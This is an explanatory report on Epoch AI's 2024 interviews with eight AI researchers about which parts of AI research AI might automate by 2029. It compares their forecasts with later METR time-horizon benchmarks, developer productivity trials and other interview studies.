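# Epoch AI's 2024 interviews with AI researchers on automating AI research and development

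## The interviews of 2024: who was asked, and how they described their work

In August 2024 Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, published interviews with eight AI researchers about how far AI might take over their jobs. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, asked them what their work consisted of, which parts of it AI could do within five years, and what tests would show that this automation had begun. AI research and development (AI R&D) here means the work of AI researchers and engineers (choosing ideas, building and running experiments, and interpreting results) and excludes chip design.

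The question matters because of a possible feedback loop, in which an AI system that does AI research helps to build its successor, and the successor does the research better or faster. People often call the extreme version an "intelligence explosion". *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) lists four frictions that work against this loop. Improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Experiments need computing power ("compute") and data. Some tasks may be hard to automate. And some processes take time, such as training runs of three months or more.

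They measure the first friction with r, the "returns to research effort", which compares the growth in research labour with the growing difficulty of the research. Once AI does all the work, progress speeds up if r is above 1, holds steady if it is 1 and slows if it is below 1. They cite highly uncertain estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. They have no such number for the third friction because data are missing on which tasks will stay hard to automate. Owen tried to fill that gap two years earlier by asking the people who do the tasks.

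### AI and AI forecasts in mid-2024

The best public models at the time were GPT-4 and its close rivals. Programmers mostly used them through coding assistants such as GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a person types. Agents, which are language models with tools and memory that let them carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, were newer and much less reliable. They could sometimes fix a real reported problem in a software project from start to finish.

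Often they got stuck. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, read through 31 failed attempts by an agent running on a late-2023 version of GPT-4. In 12 of them the agent kept repeating an action that had already failed, and in 8 it gave up midway or handed in an answer without checking it. GPT-4o, from May 2024, recovered from mistakes better, but it sometimes wrote a script by issuing a separate command for every line. Anyone who had watched this had some reason to be cautious about five-year forecasts. (The picture dates quickly: by May 2026 METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a notice that its measurements were unreliable for models that could handle tasks of more than 16 hours.)

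AI researchers had already given many forecasts of when AI would reach particular milestones. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reported an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at top AI venues. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. A different group of respondents answered nearly the same question about every occupation, and their 50% date was 2116. Nobody knows exactly why the two dates are about 70 years apart. The format of the question also had a large effect. People who named a year for a given probability put the all-tasks milestone 17 years away, while people who named a probability for a given year put it 34 years away. Of the four specific occupations in the survey, respondents expected "AI researcher" to be automated last, after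 surgeon.

Views on the feedback loop itself varied just as widely. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports responses to one version of the argument, that AI doing nearly all research would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Of 299 respondents, 29% thought the argument was likely to be broadly correct, 24% gave it about even odds and 47% thought it was unlikely to be.

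Individual forecasts for automating AI research ranged from years to centuries. A date alone does not show whether people disagree about the technology, disagree about what the job consists of, or read the question differently, so Owen asked for reasons as well as expectations. In the other established method, economists rate how suitable each kind of task is for automation, but such ratings explained only perhaps 1 to 10% of the changes in hiring and wages in earlier waves of automation. The interviews still rely on the economists' distinctions, which were useful. Automation happens task by task, so an occupation can change a great deal without disappearing. Automation of a task can be full, where the machine replaces the person, or partial, where it makes the person faster.

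### Eight researchers, one hour each

The UK government's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, paid for the work. According to *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, the aim was to explore how researchers' predictions differed and how they suggested evaluating the relevant capabilities.

Owen invited people who had published at leading conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML, or who had similar experience. The focus was on those who had devised new architectures or algorithms, improved models after their main training, or helped to build large models. Some names came from recent papers, others from existing professional contacts or from referrals. Eight people took part, and the report labels them P1 to P8:

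- Three worked at large industry laboratories, or recently had. Two worked on open-source projects, two were graduate students, and one had joined a start-up after a PhD.
- Four had experience of developing large language models, three of them mainly in training and one in evaluating finished models. The other four did research on post-training improvements, on architectures and algorithms, and on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model.
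- Six mainly did technical work themselves. Two mainly managed.

Each interview lasted an hour. The plan set aside 5 minutes for introductions, 10 to 20 for a typical day's work, 10 to 20 for predictions, 20 to 40 for two sample evaluations (tests of whether an AI system could do a particular research engineering task) and 5 to 20 for evaluations in general. The minimums add up to 50 minutes, which left only 10 to spare, so each person's five-year forecast probably drew on about 15 minutes of conversation. The largest block went to the design of tests, which fits the funder's interest.

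Owen analysed the answers using thematic coding, which meant looking for themes in the answers to each question, labelling every participant's answers by theme, and then going over the material again with the follow-up questions included. The results are counts of how many of the eight participants held each view, with quotations to show what they meant.

Owen thinks eight interviews give a sense of how researchers' views differ, and even of which views are more common. The first claim seems right, but the second seems optimistic, since replacing one interviewee could change a share by 12.5 percentage points. The results also depend on who is interviewed. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, later interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they had invited, and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than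 people at the leading companies. If the same split existed in 2024, replacing a graduate student with an employee of one of those companies could have changed the tally.

Recruiting through contacts may also skew a sample. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) draws on interviews with five researchers the interviewers knew through their professional networks, and it describes their views as most representative of people who expect fairly quick progress. Owen also recruited some participants this way, but two of the eight participants were plainly pessimistic about automation, so the skew cannot have been extreme.

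The interview plan included questions about which tasks AI might automate in the next five years, why, and with what effect, but none asking for probabilities. Most participants stressed that they had low confidence and were describing the most likely scenario. Readers therefore can't score the answers as they would a weather forecaster's, but they can check whether AI takes over the predicted tasks by August 2029, and whether it does so to the predicted extent, full or partial.

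### The research loop

Owen started with an existing account of AI research as a four-stage cycle that includes designing experiments, running them and analysing the results, and added detail from the interviews. Most or all participants gave examples of each stage.

| Stage | Task | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Creating hypotheses | High-level planning | Choosing a research direction, having ideas for improvements |
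| Creating hypotheses | Detailed planning | Planning experiments, adapting ideas, setting priorities |
| Designing experiments | Prototype engineering | Writing a first working version, trying a change of architecture, creating a dataset |
| Designing experiments | Performance engineering | Making existing code use less compute or memory, preparing it for large scale |
| Designing experiments | Debugging | Reproducing an error, finding its cause, changing the code |
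| Running experiments | Organising distributed training | Sharing out compute, submitting jobs, investigating network and hardware faults |
| Running experiments | Monitoring training runs | Reading logs, catching failures, restoring runs |
| Analysing results | Analysing results | Judging whether the results confirm the hypothesis, working out why a system behaves as it does |

Two further activities run alongside these. Six participants talked about communication, mostly informal talk within a project, and seven about studying other people's work. (In June 2026 Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) offered a much finer list, with over sixty tasks.)

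Suppose a researcher has an idea for a new model architecture. No single participant described the whole process of testing it, but their accounts fit together. P3 would begin with a short literature review to check that the idea is new. P4 would turn it into a hypothesis, for example that the change improves some measure by a certain amount, and then set up an experiment with two possible outcomes that could tell the competing hypotheses apart. When building the prototype, P3 starts from a very simple baseline and adds complexity gradually.

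At some point the code breaks. P5 gave the example of a saved model from an external library that would not load, for no obvious reason. P5 would first try it on a single machine, without splitting the work across processors, and compare the behaviour with what should happen. If that worked, P5 would scale up or add one new element at a time until the fault appeared. This debugging is a small research cycle, with a hypothesis about the cause, an experiment and a result, within the larger cycle that began with the new architecture. P3 expected about five rounds of debugging for something as complex as UL2, a method for training language models. Sometimes the odd behaviour may reveal something about the architecture rather than a mistake in the code, in which case the researcher has to rethink the original idea.

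Once the prototype works, someone may need to make it faster. P8 described timing the code, finding the slow part and reworking the algorithm, which was much more involved than quick experimentation. The next stage is running the experiments. P4 kept a large spreadsheet of planned experiments and their schedule, and filling it in took a noticeable part of the working day. P5 launched batches of runs and checked that cluster faults didn't stop any of them partway through. Only these two participants described this stage in any detail, and it was a large part of both their jobs. People who worked on small experiments barely mentioned it. Finally, researchers look in the results for ideas about what to test next. P2 gave the example of a model that scores 50% on a subtask, where finding that one behaviour causes most of the errors suggests the next hypothesis.

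Engineering involves thinking as well as routine work, because anyone who debugs has to guess at causes and devise ways to test the guesses. An AI system that debugs has to do the same. So the line between having ideas and carrying them out is less clear than it looks in the table.

Within planning, work is also divided between senior advisers, who tend to supply the broad idea, and their juniors, who work out the concrete experiments. Since people already hand work over at that point, AI might in principle do the junior's part, but the participants disagreed on whether it could.

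### Where the hours go

Six of the eight researchers stressed that planning and choosing hypotheses are extremely important. P3 called the choice of topic "such high leverage", because a project on an unimportant question stays unimportant however well the team carries it out. All eight described engineering and debugging as important and very time-consuming. Owen's main finding about the work is that ideas are vital but take little time, while implementation is slow.

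If engineering took up a fraction f of a researcher's hours and AI did all of it instantly, the researcher could get through 1/(1 − f) times as much work. That is twice as much if f is one half, and ten times as much if f is nine tenths. AI could therefore speed up research a lot without having a good research idea, but the work left to humans would limit the speed-up.

Real projects may fall well short of that ceiling, because researchers also wait for experiments to run. The researchers Forethought interviewed said that coding time typically limits small experiments, but most of them saw the running time of experiments as the main constraint on overall progress. Fast engineering would then help most with small experiments, whose results do not always predict what happens at large scale.

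The fraction f is also the weakest number in the study, which hardly gives a value for it. Nobody logged their hours, and planning overlaps with reading and designing experiments, so even the rough share of time spent on planning is unclear. The most definite figure came from P3, who put debugging at "probably like 70%" of coding time, if everything after the first failure counts as debugging. Owen calls such estimates approximate and speculative, and suggests screen recording to get better ones.

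The two published versions of the study disagree on how many participants still had engineering at the center of their jobs. In the shorter web summary, *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) wrote that engineering stayed central "in all cases", including for people who had risen to senior roles. In the full report, Owen wrote "in most cases" and added that the more senior participants spent less time on engineering as they moved into managing other researchers. The full report is the better guide, and it fits the sample, in which two people described their jobs as mainly management. Both versions could have seemed true to Owen because, as P6 said, people in AI who are not doing engineering are "almost always directly managing people who are doing the engineering". Engineering remains central to the team even when the senior person no longer does it, so AI might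 mostly save the time of junior staff.

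## What the eight researchers expected by 2029, and why they disagreed

All eight researchers expected AI tools to keep improving up to August 2029. They disagreed about how much of the research those tools would do, and Owen sorted their answers into three outlooks.

Two participants were extremely optimistic. They expected that researchers would describe an experiment in plain language and an agent would write and run the code. P7 pictured people "talking in natural language to this huge model", which would maintain the codebase, run the experiments and perhaps manage the next training run. Based on how these two said they spent their time, such agents could do at least half of their work.

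Four of the eight researchers were somewhat optimistic. They expected something like a better Copilot, or tools that check code for common mistakes. They thought AI would help with their work but take over few tasks completely. P4 thought the benefit would come mainly from faster coding, because coding was "taking up all the time from people".

The last two were pessimistic. They thought assistants would get better at routine programming but wouldn't do much for research. Language models learn by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word), which P1 called "a far cry away" from finding the simplest truth in messy data. P1 thought that ability would unlock research, mathematics and first-rate software engineering, but did not see much effort going into it. Owen does not identify the second pessimist, but it was almost certainly P8, who supplied all the sceptical quotations about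 the sample tasks described below.

Despite these differences, all eight expected automation in the next five years to come through engineering tasks such as coding and debugging, rather than creating hypotheses or analysing results. Two also mentioned generating or curating data. Owen used their answers to rate writing prototypes, debugging and monitoring training runs as easier to automate, and choosing research directions and interpreting results as harder. He placed planning experiments in detail, improving performance and organising distributed training in between, because the participants disagreed or had too little information to judge. A year later, 17 of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed described a similar order, with coding first and more autonomous research later, though they disagreed about the timing.

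### Five things AI could not yet do well

The participants named five weaknesses that AI would have to overcome. Some of them expected substantial improvement within five years.

| Obstacle | Participants who raised it | Of these, expected substantial improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 4 | 2 |
| Open-ended planning | 4 | 2 |
| Long-context reasoning | 3 | 1 |
| Deep reasoning | 2 | 0 |
| Novelty | 2 | 0 |

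These numbers may understate how many participants saw each obstacle as a problem, because participants raised the obstacles themselves in answer to open questions. The six who did not mention novelty may still have thought it was a problem.

Unreliable work is a particular problem in research because researchers need to learn from failed experiments. P5 imagined asking an agent to implement a method from a paper, test it and report back. If the agent's code does not compile and it reports that the task failed, the researcher may not know whether the method doesn't work or the agent made a mistake. It is usually easier to tell whether an agent has fixed a bug, since the researcher can check whether the error has gone away. Owen gives this as one reason debugging might be easier to automate than analysis.

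Open-ended planning means working out what to do when nobody has specified the steps. P6's example was asking an agent to find a way to raise a model's score on some test from 75% to 80% when there is no error to fix. P6 expected such tasks to become much more common, and thought they would be harder to automate.

Long-context reasoning is the ability to use a large amount of material at once, such as all the code in a project. In 2024 companies were advertising models that could take in millions of tokens, but P2 called the length of text a model can process "orthogonal to your ability to actually use that context". A model might accept the whole codebase and still miss that a change in one file breaks another.

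Deep reasoning, as participants described it, includes foreseeing how one design decision affects several connected parts of a system. P1 gave the example of designing deep learning code in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its graphics chips. The designer needs an abstraction that covers most of what researchers want to do and also suits the hardware. P1 found GPT-4's reasoning "a little bit too shallow" for that.

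Novelty is a problem because AI does worse on tasks far from anything in its training data. P6 pointed to training methods that had never worked on small models and then worked on large ones, so that there was little earlier experience to learn from. Some work is also missing from the data because nobody writes it down. P5 spent much time on faults in large computing clusters, which a typical research paper would not mention, and P1 had to reverse-engineer the design of chips to write faster code for them. (Owen counts two participants under novelty, but the examples come from three, so the count may be one too low.)

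None of the researchers who mentioned deep reasoning or novelty expected AI to improve substantially at it by 2029. Creating hypotheses and analysing results depend most on those two abilities and open-ended planning, which explains why even the optimists expected people to keep doing the planning and analysis. But this expectation rests on a few people's intuitions about how quickly hard problems would be solved, and Owen found that such intuitions varied a great deal even among researchers who agreed on what the hard problems were.

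### Obstacles outside the model

An AI system that can do a task may still not be worth using for it. Epoch AI's *Challenges in predicting AI automation* points out that most methods of forecasting automation neglect costs, incentives and changes in workflow. The interviews let participants discuss such factors, and they raised three that could slow automation.

The first was the time it takes to check AI's work. All four participants who discussed reliability said that someone would have to inspect an unreliable system's output, and that slow inspection could cancel the benefit of using it. P2 had already spent time finding errors in generated code. Human engineers can explain what their code is for, but P2 thought AI's explanations were weaker and less connected to the code's original purpose, which makes checking harder. Checking time affects assistants as well as agents.

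Three participants thought computing power might run short. They expected engineers to solve ordinary problems such as connecting an agent to the laboratory's code, but were less sure that agents would use compute efficiently. If agents needed a lot of it, laboratories might prefer to use spare compute for experiments and bigger models. But one of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed suggested that $100,000 of compute might be worth $1 million in researchers' salaries, in which case a laboratory would probably find the compute for its agents.

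Forethought asked its five interviewees to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee of an AI company and that each copy thought 30 times as fast as a person, giving the company 900 times as much intellectual labour. The company would get enough extra compute to run the copies, but experiments would still need their own compute. The interviewees guessed that progress would be only 2 to 20 times faster, largely because it would still have to wait for experiments to run.

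The third obstacle is that researchers might lose knowledge they need if they hand over the coding. Two participants said that researchers need to know the details of an implementation to understand their results and think of the next hypothesis. P8, who put this most strongly, thought that good research on something nobody has done before required "writing it out yourself and seeing all the decisions you have to make", because the researcher needs to remember those decisions when something goes wrong.

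There is now some evidence that people who delegate coding to AI understand less, which is part of P8's argument. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a small web game. Those who used a coding agent did the task better but understood their code much less well than those who had to write it with a chatbot's help. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cites an experiment in which professional engineers who learned a new software library with AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz, with the losses mostly among people who delegated the work. Neither experiment involved original research, so neither tested P8's claim that the lost understanding would make the research worse. The loss could also matter less if the agent that wrote the code can debug it later.

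### Two sample tasks

To get more than general impressions, Owen showed participants two tasks from tests then under development. Both tasks were too hard for the AI systems of the time but easier than solving an open research problem.

In the first task, the agent must run a well-defined experiment with sparse attention. Attention is the part of a language model that relates each token in a text to the other tokens. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples them. Sparse attention reduces the work by computing only some of them. At a sparsity of 0.9, as *The Sparse Frontier* (Nawrot, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the term, the model computes 10% of the comparisons, and the programmer must decide which 10%. One method compares each token only with those in a moving window of nearby tokens and a few at the start of the text.

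The agent receives the code and weights of an existing model. It has to replace the ordinary attention with a sparse version, train the model a little further to adapt it to the change, and measure its performance. This was very close to the work of one participant, P4, who had spent at least a month implementing and testing variants of sparse attention from the literature.

P7 noted that calling such a task well defined could mean either that the agent has the documentation a human researcher would have, or that its training data already contains examples of the solution. P7 thought the second kind of success would be less useful, since research often involves things for which there are no examples. Over 150 papers had "sparse attention" in their titles between January 2025 and January 2026, according to Nawrot and colleagues, so a recent model that passes this test may be relying on examples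 in its training data.

The second task is to find and fix a CUDA stream concurrency bug. A graphics chip can take jobs from several queues, or streams, at once. A bug can occur when two jobs use the same data and neither waits for the other. PyTorch's *CUDA Stream Sanitizer* (2022), the documentation for a tool that detects such bugs, gives a small example. One job fills a table with random numbers, and a job in another stream multiplies every number by five. If the second job starts too early, it may read parts of the table that are still empty, or the first job may overwrite some of its results. The fix is one line that makes the second stream wait, but finding where that line belongs in a large program is hard, especially since the bug may depend on timing and not appear in every run.

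Five of the eight thought that AI able to carry out well-defined experiments by itself would speed up AI R&D greatly. Six thought so of AI that could debug by itself. Nearly all the participants avoided putting a number on debugging, and six of them stressed how much bugs vary in difficulty. Three thought that help with relatively easy bugs would already be significant. P5, for instance, would have been glad of suggested patches for the simple ones and of ideas about what to try next. (Hard ones remain a problem for AI: GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*.)

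P8 objected that both tasks were too easy to matter. P8 called the sparse attention task "not that complicated" and said automating it would save "hours or days in a multi-month project". In P8's worst debugging problems, the program ran without any error message but gave mathematically wrong results, and nothing pointed to the cause. P8 thought that AI able to solve those would be "infinitely more useful". PyTorch's tool gives this objection some support, since ordinary software could already detect many bugs of the kind in the sample task, while no such tool can generally find why a correct-looking program gives the wrong answer.

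### Doubts about arrival and doubts about usefulness

The two pessimists also thought that AI able to do both tasks might not speed up research much. The other six agreed that such AI would make a large difference, but only two of them expected it within five years.

In the web summary, Owen attributed the disagreement mostly to different expectations about when AI would automate engineering. In the full report, he recognised that the pessimists might expect similar progress in AI's abilities but still doubt that it would help research. The full report's explanation fits the interviews better. P1 and P8 doubted that capable agents would arrive soon, but seeing agents do the sample tasks would not be enough to change their minds. It would show that the four somewhat optimistic participants had been too cautious. Refuting P8 would take evidence that research itself had become much faster, or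 that AI could handle bugs that produce no error messages.

Experts at a July 2025 workshop had a similar difficulty. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that people with different expectations also made different assumptions about how AI research works, so new data on automation might not settle the argument.

The participants also disagreed partly because they had different jobs. P4 said that an agent able to carry out well-defined experiments would automate 60% of P4's time. P1 thought that an assistant working alongside a researcher could bring an improvement of "at most" 20 to 50%, and called even that optimistic. Owen did not convert these figures into speed-ups, so the calculations that follow are not part of the study.

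If AI takes over 60% of P4's work and needs no supervision, P4 could produce at most 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 times as much as before. P1's ceiling for assistants is 1.2 to 1.5 times, equivalent to saving a sixth to a third of a researcher's hours. For P8, saving three days on a project of sixty working days would give 1/(1 − 0.05), or about 1.05 times the output. The same agent might therefore more than double the output of a researcher who spends months trying variants of attention, but make little noticeable difference to one who does other work.

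P4's figure falls quickly once it includes time spent checking the agent's work. If the agent does 60 of every 100 hours of work and checking takes a quarter as long as doing that work by hand, P4 spends 40 hours on the remaining tasks and 15 on checking, and produces 100/55 = 1.8 times as much. If checking takes half as long, the total is 70 hours and the gain falls to 1.4 times, which is within P1's range for a mere assistant. If it takes just as long, there is no gain. These figures assume that P4 has enough compute to run the additional experiments and that the checks catch the agent's mistakes, so real gains could be lower.

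### How to tell whether automation has begun

Five participants would have measured uplift, meaning how much more researchers get done with AI than without it. This is not surprising, since so much depends on how people use the AI. The two extremely optimistic participants wanted to test agents working by themselves, as in the sample tasks. The somewhat optimistic ones saw advantages in both approaches, and the pessimists were the most emphatic about studying researchers' productivity. Each group tended to favour the measurement that would detect the kind of automation it expected.

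Three participants were particularly worried that agent tests would not track automation in practice. Most AI tools in 2024 helped a person, and a test of agents working alone could show almost no progress while assistants were saving researchers hours every week. The opposite error is possible too, if an agent passes a tidy test and then fails on real work. Several participants suggested ways to make the tests more informative:

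- Four wanted more variety, with different codebases and levels of difficulty, so that a good score couldn't come from one familiar example.
- Two wanted to know about reliability, for instance by comparing an agent's average performance with its best.
- P5 proposed dividing the attention task into perhaps 15 steps and scoring each separately, because an agent might choose good settings for an experiment even if it could not yet write the code.

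Uplift studies also have problems. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that controlled comparisons need skilled, expensive participants, and that results from different years are hard to compare because people's skills differ. Staff surveys are cheaper but less objective. Chan and colleagues recommend using several measures together. Owen had also leaned towards combining measures, using productivity studies for assistants and agent tests to detect a rapid acceleration.

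P1 doubted that agents would speed up research soon, but gave the best reason for testing them. P1 thought the important question was when AI would stop complementing researchers' labour and start replacing it. The ceiling of 20 to 50% applied only to AI that helps researchers do their jobs. If AI began doing those jobs instead, P1 thought, AI R&D could accelerate suddenly and substantially.

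## First tests of the expectations, late 2024 to spring 2026

The eight participants had disagreed about whether to test agents working alone or to measure how much faster people work with AI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, later did both. Its 2025 results seemed to contradict each other. Agents could complete programming tasks that took a person an hour or two, yet AI slowed experienced programmers down on tasks of about that length.

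### Agents against human experts

In November 2024, three months after Owen's report, METR released seven research engineering tasks that people and AI agents could attempt under similar conditions, described in *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024). One task is to speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model (trains it a little further) without changing the result. Another is to write faster code for a graphics chip. A third is to predict the best settings for a large training run from small experiments. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting solution, and a score of 1 means matching a strong solution that an expert had prepared.

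Sixty-one human experts made 71 eight-hour attempts at the tasks. With two hours per task, the best AI agents, which ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the agents. With 32 hours, split across several attempts with only the best counted, the experts scored about twice as high. The agents could try many things while a person was still reading the code, but they gained less from extra time.

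These scores are for models from late 2024. METR later included RE-Bench in a larger collection of tasks. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), even an expanded version of that collection was "nearly saturated" by February 2026, meaning that the best models solved so much of it that it was of little use for comparing them.

RE-Bench also partly tests open-ended planning. Several of its tasks give the agent a number to improve and no list of steps, which resembles P6's example of raising a model's score when there is no error to fix. So part of what P6 expected to be hard turned out to be fairly tractable, at least where a computer can score the result. RE-Bench does not test whether an agent can decide which number is worth improving.

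### From minutes to days

METR uses its larger collection of tasks to estimate a "time horizon" for each model. Skilled people first do the tasks to show roughly how long each one takes a human. METR then runs the model as an agent on every task and fits a curve to its successes and failures. In a simple form of the curve, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. If β were 1, the agent would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person a quarter of h.

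The horizon measures the difficulty of the work, not how long an agent can keep working. When agents complete a task, they are usually several times faster than people.

| Model | Date | Estimated 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | released May 2024 | under 10 minutes |
| o3 | released April 2025 | about 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | released August 2025 | about 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | released November 2025 | about 4 hours 49 minutes |
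| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | reported November 2026 | about a working week |

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. From o3 to the early Mythos Preview it grew almost ninefold in 11 months, doubling every three and a half months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended METR's measurements to much longer tasks that November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the new doubling time as 3.6 months.

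The individual estimates are imprecise. METR (2026) gave a 95% interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes for Opus 4.5, and the interval for the early Mythos Preview was 8.5 to 55 hours. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) changed its task collection in January 2026, the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

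The trend holds up better than the individual numbers. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in the human times could move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. (One possible bias remains untested: METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks.)

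Doubling the time horizon doesn't always mean the same amount of progress, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes the gains of 2024, when the best models were still in the 2-to-30-minute range, somewhat less impressive, but it doesn't diminish those of 2025 and 2026.

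By spring 2026, an agent could do about half of a set of programming tasks that each take a skilled person two working days. Four of the eight participants had expected something like a better Copilot by 2029, which already looked too cautious about what agents can do by themselves.

### What the tasks leave out

METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, and a program can score most of them. Research work often has none of these features. METR compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers, who lack the background knowledge of someone who has worked on a project for years. A task that takes a newcomer two hours may take the project's maintainer 20 minutes. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when an automatic test scored it.

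A 50% success rate can also mean that an agent reliably completes some tasks and reliably fails others. On tasks of roughly an hour and a half to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and gave mixed results on the rest. A researcher who knew which tasks GPT-5 always completed could delegate those with little checking. In 2024, P5 worried that researchers would often not know, and would mistake an agent's failure for a failure of the idea.

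Models mostly fell short in later tests with human judges. In November 2026, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. METR's update of the same month included tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers, who found none of them useful. However, Faisal reports that METR rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it.

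These results fit the order the eight participants expected, with engineering automated before the choice of what to study. But METR has only a few tasks that test judgment, so they give little idea of how long it will take to automate that choice.

### People working with AI

Five of the eight participants had wanted to measure uplift. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) did this for METR in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists for large open-source projects they knew well. They split bigger jobs into pieces of an hour or two. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI use.

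Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed AI had cut their time by 20%.

The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and had to read the rest before rejecting them. Four of Owen's participants had warned of this extra work, and here it seems to have helped cancel out the benefit of using AI.

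In 2025, METR worried that readers would take the slowdown as proof that AI tools were useless, even though it had recently shown that AI could do tasks that took people one to two hours. The two results conflict less than they seem to. The time-horizon tasks suit a capable newcomer and end when an automatic test passes. The developers in the trial were experts on their own projects, so they had less to gain from help, and they had more to check because their code had to be good enough for other people to maintain.

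METR started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. By then it had trouble finding people who would work without AI. METR (2026) reported these raw results:

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 developers from the first trial | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| 47 new developers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

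Both intervals include zero effect. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, fairly objected to posts that presented the 18% as an established gain. But the figures are probably too low, because the trial was losing the people and tasks that AI helped most. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

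METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off some developers. Task times had become a poor measure too, because people who ran several agents at once did other work while they waited. METR concluded that AI was likely speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data were only very weak evidence of how much.

Studies that lack a control group working without AI can instead compare people using different models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster, much as in RE-Bench, with either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. That is a large difference between two models from the same year, but the pilot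 covered only one task and didn't compare either model with no AI.

### How far to trust people's estimates

In the first trial, developers believed AI sped them up when it slowed them down, which is a problem for every interview about productivity. On a job that would take 100 minutes without AI, they took about 119 minutes with it and believed they took 80. They overestimated their speed by a factor of 119/80, or roughly 1.5. An error that large would cancel even the top of P1's range for assistants, 20 to 50%.

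The trial covered one small group using the tools of early 2025, so it does not justify dividing every estimate by 1.5. People may misjudge agents differently from assistants, and the error could even go the other way. Still, the developers were judging work they had just finished, while Owen's participants were guessing about tools that did not yet exist. The participants probably knew much more about what their jobs involved, and where AI went wrong, than about how many hours AI would save, so their ranking of tasks deserves more trust than their percentages.

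In May 2026 METR made a similar criticism of a staff survey by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It faulted the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and noted that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

### Two more sets of interviews

Forethought held its interviews in March 2024, five months before Owen's report, and published them six months after it. They are therefore a second record of opinion from about the same period. Field and colleagues held their interviews in August and September 2025, after agents had become common.

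| | Owen | Forethought | Field and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 8, from industry, open-source projects and universities | 5 current or former employees of leading AI companies | 25: 11 current or former employees of leading AI companies, 9 academics, 5 others |
| Main question | Which tasks will AI take over in five years? | How much faster would progress be if AI did all the research? | How will AI automate AI research, and what are the risks? |
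| Obstacles raised most | Reliability and open-ended planning (4 each) | Running time and compute for experiments (most) | Ideas harder than execution (15), compute (11) |

Owen's and Forethought's participants named different obstacles partly because they were asked different questions. Forethought's scenario assumed AI workers as good as the people they replaced, so reliability was unlikely to come up, and the main remaining delay was waiting for experiments. Owen asked about the next five years, when unreliable agents were an obvious difficulty. "Compute" also did not always mean the same thing, since Owen's participants were thinking of running agents and Forethought's were thinking of running experiments.

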